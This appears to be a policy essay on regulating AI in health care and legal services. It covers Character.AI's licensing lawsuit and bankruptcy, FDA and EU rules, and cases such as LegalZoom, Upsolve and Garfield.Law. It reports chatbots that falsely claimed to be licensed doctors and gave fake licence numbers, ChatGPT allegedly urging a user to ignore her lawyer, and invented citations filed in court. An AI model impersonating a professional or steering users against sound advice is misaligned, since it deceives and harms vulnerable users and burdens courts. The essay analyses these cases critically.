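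The strongest part of the state's case is the allegation that Emilie falsely claimed to have a licence. The claim that Emilie practised medicine is weaker because, on the alleged facts, it offered an assessment but did not complete one or recommend a drug. If the state wins only on the licence claim, a chatbot could give the same advice as long as it never said it was a doctor.

The company declined to comment on the suit. But *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that it told the Associated Press it posts disclaimers saying that characters are not real people and that users should treat what they say as fiction and not rely on them for professional advice. This is a reasonable defence for an entertainment site whose users often want a character to stay in role. It is less convincing when a user asks directly whether the doctor has a licence and is given a licence number.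 The 45,500 interactions don't settle the point, since nobody knows how many of those users believed Emilie was a psychiatrist.

Jordan Cohen, a health-care lawyer not involved in the case, expects the company to also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, according to TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*. A user may have written Emilie's description, but the company's own model generated the conversation, and Cohen thinks courts may hesitate to extend the protection to that conversation. The company could also argue that the Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech. It made this argument in an earlier Florida case over a teenager's suicide, but the judge was not prepared to accept it at that stage, and the parties later settled.

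By late July, no court had ruled that Character.AI broke the law, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but federal law exempts governments that are enforcing their regulations rather than collecting money. Pennsylvania wants an injunction, so its lawsuit can probably continue. But the defendant is selling the business. Two days after the filing, attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address the protection of children and users' privacy, as reported in Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. They also wanted any buyer to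 remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

On 2 December Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder. Its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million and says the platform will keep operating. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid is cash and that state regulators are still pressing their objections before a court hearing this month.

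The Medical Practice Act will apply to the buyer as it did to the seller. But an injunction against the seller might not bind the buyer, so Pennsylvania may have to sue again. It could also end up without a ruling on whether a chatbot's maker can practise medicine, which is what other states most want to know.

Even a clear victory would cover only one company, and the state would need a separate case against each of the others. A month after the suit, Spotlight PA reporters got false Pennsylvania licence numbers from companion chatbots on five more sites (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). On some of these sites, the reporter had to write the description of the doctor first, and a person who does that is unlikely to be fooled.

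### California's ban on implying a licence

California passed a law specifically for AI, AB 489, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state already barred people from using titles such as "doctor" to imply a health licence they don't have. AB 489 applies those rules to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functions. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the licensing board for the profession concerned can seek an injunction.

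If Emilie had talked to an investigator in Sacramento, its false claim to hold a licence would have been enough to break AB 489, and the state would not have had to prove that the company practised medicine. But AB 489 covers only what a system claims to be, regardless of the quality of its advice. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice complies if it does not claim a licence.

Enforcement may also be difficult. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences analyzed SB 903, a 2026 bill to restrict AI in therapy, and warned that if a chatbot provides restricted services without naming a profession, it is unclear whether the medical, psychology or nursing board, or the Board itself, would handle the case. The Board expected the bill to lead to roughly 150 more complaints a year about its own licensees and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them, but it could not estimate the work that AI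 companies would create. The AI complaints it described from the past year all concerned therapists, including one who had accidentally pasted a client's personal details into an AI tool.

According to Manatt Health's count, six of the chatbot laws that other states passed in the first seven months of 2026 forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health providers. No state had passed a new ban covering all health professions.

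Brown (2026) argues in *No AI Law, No Problem* that there is no regulatory gap even without such statutes, because licensing laws usually apply regardless of the technology used. He is probably right that states can already stop an AI system from posing as a doctor. But these laws can only forbid, so they don't help a state that wants to permit a safe system.

### What the FDA covers

The FDA can demand evidence before a medical device goes on sale, and software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A company that sells an unauthorised device risks seizure of the product, a court order and fines.

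In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional check the reasons, so that they need not rely mainly on the recommendation.

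The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Previously, it treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one answer is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The exemption still doesn't cover software that advises patients directly or acts without a clinician, so LaRocco and colleagues concluded that autonomous prescribing falls under the FDA.

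The exemption assumes that doctors check the product's advice. In trials, clinicians have rejected good advice and accepted bad advice, so that assumption is a weak reason to skip testing the product.

General chatbots mostly fall outside the medical device rules because the definition of a device depends on what the maker intends the product to do. A company can say that its model provides general information, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

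### Product or practice

Federal law forbids the FDA to interfere with a practitioner's authority to prescribe any legally sold device for any condition. Similarly, the FDA decides whether a company may market a drug for epilepsy, but a doctor may prescribe it for migraine, and the state medical board can discipline the doctor if that was careless. This division of authority works as long as the product is separate from the person making the decision, but software that decides whether to renew a prescription is both the product and the decision-maker.

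A company that sells such software has good reason to describe it as medical practice, which states regulate. A state waiver can cover the whole service, while FDA clearance requires evidence for a defined use and sometimes a new review after a major update. Character.AI, by contrast, is better off denying that its characters practise medicine.

The argument for leaving prescribing software to the states has several weaknesses. The federal law protects the judgement of health-care practitioners, but most states do not recognise a program as one. A state also can't change the federal definition of a device by granting a waiver. Congress has exempted administrative software too, but a company can't easily claim that exemption for software that asks about side effects and applies clinical guidelines, as Doctronic's does. The FDA therefore probably has power over Utah's pilot, but it has signalled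 that it does not plan to use it.

The federal route is open to at least some language models. In late June the company UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its software, which talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits set by their clinician. Manatt Health describes it as the first cleared medical software in which patients deal directly with a large language model. The clearance is some evidence against Bressman's doubt that the FDA's methods can handle such models, but this software does a narrow task under a clinician's limits. A system that could treat any complaint would be much harder to test.

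### Agencies that act after the fact, and insurers

Consumer agencies can punish deception by any company, licensed or not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against a company that advertised a "robot lawyer" with claims it couldn't support. MG+M's *Curb Your AI* (2026) wrongly describes this as an order against practising law without a licence, but the FTC has no power to decide who may practise law.

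Patients can also sue AI companies. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Such suits may compensate one person and deter other companies, but they come after the injury. States introduced about 20 bills on AI liability in the first seven months of 2026 and passed none.

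Insurers have some power too, because they can refuse to pay. Colorado now bars public and private insurers from paying for psychotherapy by an AI system. In contrast, Medicare's new programme for long-term illnesses encourages automation. It pays at most $180 to $360 per patient a year, so little that Manatt Health expects providers to rely heavily on automation. Refusing to pay does little to stop a service that patients can afford themselves, such as a $4 prescription renewal.

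### A national licence and H.R. 238

AI companies want one licence that is valid in every state. Bergman and colleagues would instead have a federal office certify systems and let the states decide what each system may do. The companies' plan would require Congress to override state laws on who may practise medicine. The Department of Veterans Affairs set a small precedent in 2016 when it freed its own nurse practitioners from state supervision rules. A licence covering every private clinic would go much further than that change, which applied to federal employees in federal hospitals.

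Federal law lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law". H.R. 238, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would count an AI system as such a practitioner if the state has authorised it to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it as a device. Under Utah's pilot, by contrast, a doctor remains the named prescriber.

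If both approvals were required, a state could not let untested software prescribe, and the FDA could not impose prescribing software on an unwilling state. The bill doesn't specify who would discipline the system or pay for its mistakes. It also leaves in place the separate federal law on controlled substances, such as opioids. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

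### The federal effort to override state AI laws

The White House has been trying to remove some of the AI rules that states have been adding. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and the Commerce Department to publish a review of such laws by 11 March 2026. The Commerce Department had not published the review by late July.

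An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the federal government has to persuade a court or Congress to do it. It has had some success in court. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law that required AI developers to guard against discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and a federal court then paused enforcement. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one. State legislators had been trying to soften it for a year, so the lawsuit was not the only cause.

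In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It would exempt laws on how people use AI and laws that apply to everyone, so Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act would survive. It is less certain whether AB 489 would, because California could call it a rule about use while a developer could argue that it dictates how to build the model. Senator Marsha Blackburn's competing draft would also override state AI laws, but it would let injured people sue AI developers.

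None of these drafts would authorise AI to do a licensed professional's work. If Congress removed the states' AI rules but left their licensing laws in place, companies would face fewer safety requirements but still could not prescribe medication in most states.

### What the EU decides and what it leaves to national law

The European Union separates the regulation of AI products from the regulation of professions more clearly. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. These include medical software that already needs an outside check under the EU's device rules, systems that triage emergency patients, and systems that help judges interpret the law. Software that helps a lawyer advise a client is not on the list.

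Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. They must also consider misuse they could reasonably foresee, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI*. An example might be a clinic that lets a triage tool act alone, against its instructions. Most breaches can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A large company could ignore a $5,000 citation, but not a fine of that size.

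The EU's AI Act does not decide who may practise medicine or law, and the EU's treaties leave the organisation of health care to its member states. A company could therefore meet every European safety requirement for prescription software and sell it in all 27 countries, but a pharmacist in any of them might still have to refuse a prescription that no doctor had signed. The Act also doesn't require the person overseeing an AI system to belong to a profession, only to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

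Much of this is not yet in force. The Act's bans on the most harmful uses have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission has separately proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, because the device rules already cover them. European law divides these powers clearly, but there is no record yet of how well the division works.

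### Authorising, testing and punishing

No American body can do all three for clinical AI:

| Body | Authorise a task | Test the system | Punish the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| State licensing board | Only within the law that the legislature wrote | No | By seeking a court order or a small fine |
| State AI office with a sandbox | Yes, for a limited time | It monitors results, largely from the company's data | By ending the waiver |
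| FDA | No | Yes, if the software is a device | Yes |
| FTC and state attorneys general | No | No | Yes, mainly for deception |
| Courts in private suits | No | Only in judging a past harm | By awarding damages |

State legislatures could fill some of the gaps. Vermont forbids companies to offer mental health services unless a professional provides them, but it exempts studies overseen by a research review board, so AI therapy can go ahead in studies that measure its results. Connecticut has ordered a plan for a sandbox, due by January 2028, and the plan must consider whether several states could recognise one another's waivers. The August version of the Cicero Institute's bill would go furthest, by letting the director of the state's licensing division license a service, hold it to a benchmark and suspend it. The director would need six votes from a new nine-member board to adopt a benchmark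 that materially restricts AI companies.

California's regulation of driverless cars suggests that a state can hold legal power over AI companies without replacing the federal regulator. In American law, a federal agency used to be responsible for vehicle safety while states licensed drivers, a division similar to the one in medicine. When cars began to drive themselves, California's Department of Motor Vehicles started issuing permits to the companies. It requires evidence of safety before it lets cars operate without a human driver. In October 2023, it suspended Cruise's permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian and the department accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Federal regulators kept their power to order recalls.

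California also requires companies that test driverless cars to show that they can pay at least $5 million in damages. A licence for clinical AI would need a similar rule, because a fine or court award is of little use against a bankrupt company.

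## Legal services under bar control and under independent regulators

Several kinds of legal regulator have already ruled on similar software. In most American states, lawyers and judges decide who may give legal advice. In England and Wales, anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, and regulators independent of practising lawyers license people to give the rest. Utah and Arizona have tried something in between.

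### Advice that only a lawyer may give

Each American state defines legal practice for itself. New York's highest court, for example, counts legal advice and opinions "directed to particular clients" as legal practice. A lower court there applied the rule to a paralegal who, without a lawyer's supervision, had used independent judgement to help someone fill in a form. Courts can punish offenders for contempt, and the state's attorney general can sue them, according to *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York.

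People may represent themselves, but a friend without a licence may not do the legal work for them. The law was once looser. Indiana's 1851 constitution let every voter practise law, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026).

These old laws are hard to apply to chatbots. Illinois has banned corporations from providing legal services since 1917. That ban seems to cover what Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of doing, but the insurer sued under an older law written for unlicensed individuals. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice" but denies that the tool can have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Kalish thinks OpenAI wants the benefit of two conflicting positions. The case was still pending in October.

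### LegalZoom and the North Carolina State Bar

LegalZoom sells wills, deeds and company papers online. The customer answers a questionnaire, and software puts the answers into a template. The North Carolina State Bar, the agency that regulates the state's lawyers, cleared the company to operate in 2003, according to the ABA Journal, but later reversed its decision.

The North Carolina State Bar's *Letter of Caution* (2008) ordered LegalZoom to stop preparing legal documents for customers. The company had argued that it only wrote down what customers told it. The bar's committee replied that turning answers into a finished document takes legal judgement, "even if that judgment is part of an automated software design system". That reasoning would also apply to a modern chatbot. The committee identified no customer whom the documents had harmed, and LegalZoom's template for setting up a company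 was the one the state government offered.

LegalZoom sued North Carolina's bar in 2011. It added a competition suit in 2015, after the Supreme Court ruled against the state's dental board, according to Today's General Counsel's *Antitrust Settlement Lets LegalZoom Operate in N. Carolina* (2015). The two sides settled that October. The North Carolina Superior Court's *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. North Carolina State Bar* (2015) required LegalZoom to let customers see the template or the finished document before paying, and to tell them that it was no substitute for a lawyer. A North Carolina lawyer had to review every template, including all the clauses that might appear in it. The company also had to disclose its address, and it could not limit its liability or force customers to bring disputes in another state.

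The law professor Barton, in *LegalZoom Fought the North Carolina Bar and LegalZoom Won*, notes that LegalZoom said it was already having lawyers review its forms and warning its customers. The bar also agreed to support a new law. Federal competition officials told legislators that legal document software keeps prices down and widens access, according to Law360's *DOJ, FTC Say Legal Documents Software Helps Consumers* (2016). The North Carolina General Assembly's *Exemption and additional requirements for website providers* (2016) kept the settlement's conditions and added a complaints process. Companies must register with the bar, which may not refuse them or charge more than $100 to register and $50 a year to renew.

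Eight years after the bar's letter, the legislature replaced a ban with a few inexpensive safeguards. These would not work for a language model. A lawyer can read every clause of a template in advance, but not the new text a model writes for each customer.

### Free advice on debt in New York

About a quarter of lawsuits in New York's state courts are over debts. In 70 to 90 per cent of these cases, the person being sued never responds and loses automatically, even if the claim is baseless. The state offers a one-page tick-box form for responding, but some of the boxes involve legal ideas such as "laches", a defence against a creditor who has waited unreasonably long to sue.

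Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers to advise people on which boxes to tick. One was John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx whose neighbours often ask him for such help. The volunteers would charge nothing, follow lawyers' rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and keep to a guide that outside experts had reviewed. Both sides agreed that giving this advice would break New York law. Upsolve argued that the law violated its right to free speech.

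In 2022 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing the law against the programme. The appeals court overturned that order in September 2025. It agreed that the law restricts speech but held that the restriction does not depend on the message, so New York had to meet a less demanding test. Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test on 6 March 2026 and dismissed the case. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to review the appeals court's ruling on 30 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026).

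Kaplan reasoned that incompetent or dishonest advice is most dangerous when someone who is being sued relies on it. New York did not have to accept Upsolve's assurance that its volunteers would give good advice. The state also leaves much speech unrestricted. Upsolve could publish its whole training guide online, as the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) show, but could not advise a particular person about a particular case. Kaplan accepted that shorter training might protect clients well enough, but he thought the legislature should make that choice.

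His ruling therefore doesn't show that the rule does more good than harm. He wrote that no outside evidence could prove the licensing requirements unreasonably burdensome, so the state never had to compare the risk of bad advice with the harm to people who get none. Upsolve has appealed again. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, the main question is whether the state must produce evidence that the advice hurts anyone.

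Lawyers' self-interest does not explain all the opposition. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* reports that legal aid organisations, consumer-law experts and civil rights groups supported the state in the first appeal, while the NAACP and libertarian groups supported Upsolve. Legal aid lawyers don't charge their clients, so they would be unlikely to lose fees to free volunteers.

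An AI company that raised a free speech defence in New York would probably face the same test. It could publish a guide to the form, but if it used software to ask someone about their debt and tell them which box to tick, it would be doing what Upsolve's volunteers are not allowed to do.

### What lawyers may do with AI themselves

Lawyers have much more freedom. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which allows lawyers to use generative AI and explains how their existing duties apply. They must understand what a tool can and cannot do, and check its output as closely as the task requires. They need a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard clause in the client's contract is not enough. Managers must train and supervise their staff. The opinion is not binding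 by itself, because state courts make the rules lawyers must follow.

The opinion also limits fees. If AI cuts the time needed for a draft from five hours to one, including checking, a lawyer who charges $300 an hour may bill $300, not $1,500. A fixed fee may also have to fall if AI makes the work much faster. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports similar advice from New York's bar association, which also told lawyers not to charge clients for time spent learning a new tool.

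These rules protect clients from paying for work that nobody did. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes much of the opinion but argues that it "misfires" on fees. A lawyer who can't keep any of the savings has little reason to pay for an AI tool or learn to use it. The opinion also does nothing for people who can't afford even one hour of a lawyer's time.

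### The short list in England and Wales

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents about land, some probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone may give most other legal advice, although a separate law restricts advice on immigration. A Londoner could therefore get help from an unlicensed volunteer or a chatbot on which boxes to tick on a court form.

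Parliament passed the Act after a government-commissioned review criticized lawyers' associations for both representing and regulating lawyers. The associations had to separate the two jobs. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) now regulates solicitors, the lawyers who deal directly with most clients, and most of its board members are not lawyers. The Legal Services Board, which also has a lay majority, oversees the SRA and the other legal regulators. Regulators need its approval to change their rules, a power that Britain's overseer of health regulators lacks. The Act also lets non-lawyers own law firms if a regulator licenses the firm.

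The SRA is independent, but it has not always regulated well. The law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023 with more than £60 million of clients' money missing, and a review for the Legal Services Board found that the SRA had not acted adequately or effectively. The Board, which oversees the SRA, did have the power to demand improvements.

### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. It needed a licence because it conducts litigation. Its founders are Philip Young, an experienced litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist.

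A user uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. The software checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor appears solvent, then drafts a polite reminder or a formal warning letter. If the debtor refuses to pay, the software can start a claim, answer the defence and prepare the papers for trial. The reminder costs £2 and the warning letter £7.50, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. Once a claim begins, the firm takes the small fixed costs that court rules allow for such cases.

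The SRA took eight months to examine the firm and announced its approval in May 2025. According to the SRA, several safeguards apply:

- The software may not propose case law, where language models are especially likely to invent things.
- It takes a step only after the client approves it.
- Named solicitors answer for everything it produces.
- The firm watches claims more closely during the launch.
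- The firm must carry insurance, as every regulated law firm must.

The SRA also asked how the firm would check its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. These are mostly checks on the firm's procedures. The SRA announced no minimum standard for accuracy, so in that respect it was no stricter than Utah's AI office had been with Doctronic. Young told Legal Futures that he was reading all the documents in live claims and would switch to checking samples once he was confident of the results.

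Garfield's first case went to trial on 14 May 2026, according to Computer Weekly. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, was owed £7,000. Garfield drafted her claim, her reply to a counterclaim and four witness statements. A human barrister argued the case for three hours, and she won the full sum. Young said she could not have afforded lawyers to prepare the case. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* adds that users have started more than 600 claims on the platform, and that it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000 in just over a year. These figures come from the firm and work out to only about £800 for each claim started. Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case* describes Garfield as combining automated drafting with human legal oversight, so these results don't show how the software would do by itself.

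Other firms have followed. In February 2026 the SRA authorised LawFairy, which handles immigration cases entirely through AI (Thomas, *Future of law*, 2026). It completed its first case for a consumer in November, helping a Swiss national get a British visa (Rose, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, 2026). That same month the SRA-approved firm Conclusive Legal began offering fixed-price litigation, which it describes as AI-powered but "human first" (Legal Futures, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026). The numbers are still small, and one visa and one trial are weak evidence of quality.

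### Utah and Arizona

In most American states, only lawyers may own a law firm. The bar argues that an outside investor might push lawyers to put profit ahead of clients. The rule also prevents software companies from owning law firms, and lawyers from selling shares to outside investors to pay for software.

Utah's Supreme Court regulates the state's lawyers, and in August 2020 it opened a regulatory sandbox that could waive the bans on outside ownership and unlicensed practice. A company could have outside owners, let trained non-lawyers give advice, or offer advice through software. The programme's office monitored riskier services more closely, and participants had to report their services and any complaints. They provided tens of thousands of services, with roughly one complaint of harm per several thousand services.

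The low complaint rate may understate the rate of errors, because a client who loses a good defence through bad advice may never find out. Most participants also relied on lawyers for much of their work, so the complaints provide little evidence about software on its own.

In 2024 the court narrowed the programme by requiring participants to show that they would reach people in Utah whom the existing market did not serve. Some companies had used the programme mainly to bring in outside owners, and the court wanted services that widened access. Complaints had not forced the change. Researchers at Stanford Law School counted 39 authorised companies in 2022 and 11 in 2025. One of them had been the programme's first director, but the count is easy to check. The court had also moved the programme's office into the Utah State Bar, while keeping the final decision for itself.

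Arizona's Supreme Court permanently abolished the ban on outside owners, effective January 2021, and began licensing firms that have them. Each firm must appoint a lawyer to ensure it follows the ethical rules. The Stanford researchers counted 19 such firms in 2022 and 136 in 2025. Arizona does not collect the detailed reports on services that Utah does, so nobody can calculate a comparable complaint rate.

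Growth in the number of firms doesn't show that poorer people get more help. Many of Arizona's new firms handle injury claims, where lawyers already worked for a share of the damages. The AI company Eudia used an Arizona licence in 2025 to open a law firm for large companies. California has since barred its lawyers from sharing many kinds of fees with such firms in other states. Arizona's reform lets AI companies enter the legal market, but their investors may prefer clients who can pay.

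### Access, price, complaints and speed

The clearest difference between the systems is speed.

| Service | Who decided | Time taken | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom, North Carolina | The State Bar, then the legislature | Eight years from the order to stop to the new law | Allowed, with conditions |
| Upsolve, New York | The legislature, whose rule the courts have upheld | Nearly five years since Upsolve sued | Not allowed, appeal pending |
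| Garfield.Law, England and Wales | The SRA | Eight months | Allowed, with conditions |

The comparison is a little unfair to the American system, because a lawsuit takes longer than an application. But LegalZoom and Upsolve had no independent regulator to apply to. Utah tried to create one with its sandbox.

Garfield's £7.50 letter is evidence that an independent regulator can let in a very cheap service. New York's rule keeps out advice that Upsolve would have given for free. Neither case shows how prices changed across the whole market.

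The systems also helped different people. Garfield's users are owed money, while Upsolve wanted to help people being sued for it. If software makes suing cheaper and nobody helps defendants, more of them may lose cases they could have won. Young argues that defendants also benefit because they receive properly presented claims, but this is of limited use to someone who doesn't know how to answer a claim. English law would allow a service like Upsolve's, but that doesn't mean anyone will offer one.

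The systems cannot be ranked by complaints. Utah counted complaints for each service, whereas Garfield has published figures on claims and money. Complaint rates would be hard to compare even if both were available, because clients of regulated lawyers in England can use a free ombudsman, and people complain more when complaining is easier.

The countries also differ in more than who regulates. Garfield can charge so little partly because the losing side pays fixed costs in a small claim. In American courts, each side usually pays its own lawyer, so the same firm would need another source of income there. Garfield can also use one set of court rules across England and Wales, while an American firm would face a different set in each state. In most of those states, Garfield's angel investors could not own part of a law firm. That is a difference in the rules rather than in who makes them, since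 either a bar or an independent regulator could allow or ban outside owners.

The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. A 2019 survey in England and Wales found that about three in ten people with a legal problem had an unmet legal need, but it included people of all incomes and defined need differently, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The survey does suggest that many people still go without help even where only a short list of legal activities is reserved.

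### The case for the bar

The best argument for bar control is that bad legal work harms people besides the client. Judges and opponents have to read it, and they rely on lawyers not to mislead the court. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In 2025 a judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case for the same offence and referred them to the state bar. Courts have since dealt with hundreds more invented citations.

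Penalties have evidently not stopped lawyers from filing such briefs, but a judge can find the person responsible and end their career, which nobody can do to a chatbot. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18 per cent of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that, by Nippon Life's count, Graciela Dela Torre filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help in a case she had already settled. Her lawyer had told her that she could not reopen it. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT encouraged her to ignore this correct advice, and her opponent bore the expense.

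Confidentiality is the bar's other strong point. A client can admit an embarrassing fact to a lawyer, and a court will normally not force either of them to reveal the conversation. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that this protection did not cover documents that a criminal defendant had written with Anthropic's Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and the company did not promise secrecy in its terms. The same month, a court in Michigan protected a self-represented woman's exchanges with ChatGPT under a different rule, so the law is unsettled. Dela Torre allegedly uploaded her correspondence with her lawyer to ChatGPT. Someone who does that may give the other side evidence without realising it.

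These are good reasons to want a licensed person to answer for legal work that reaches a court, but weaker reasons to let lawyers decide who else may compete with them. English courts punish invented citations too. In June 2025 the High Court referred lawyers to their regulators over false citations and warned that the worst offenders could face criminal charges. Garfield's solicitors owe clients the same duty of confidentiality as other solicitors, and the SRA guarded against invented cases by forbidding the software to propose case law.

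Bar control also hasn't kept people away from unlicensed advice, since the chatbots that Escher and colleagues tested gave it in more than half of their answers. England's rules don't solve that problem, because ordinary legal advice is not on the reserved list and a chatbot's provider needs no licence to give it. A tenant in Manchester who asks a general chatbot about an eviction therefore gets no ombudsman, no compulsory insurance and no solicitor to hold responsible.
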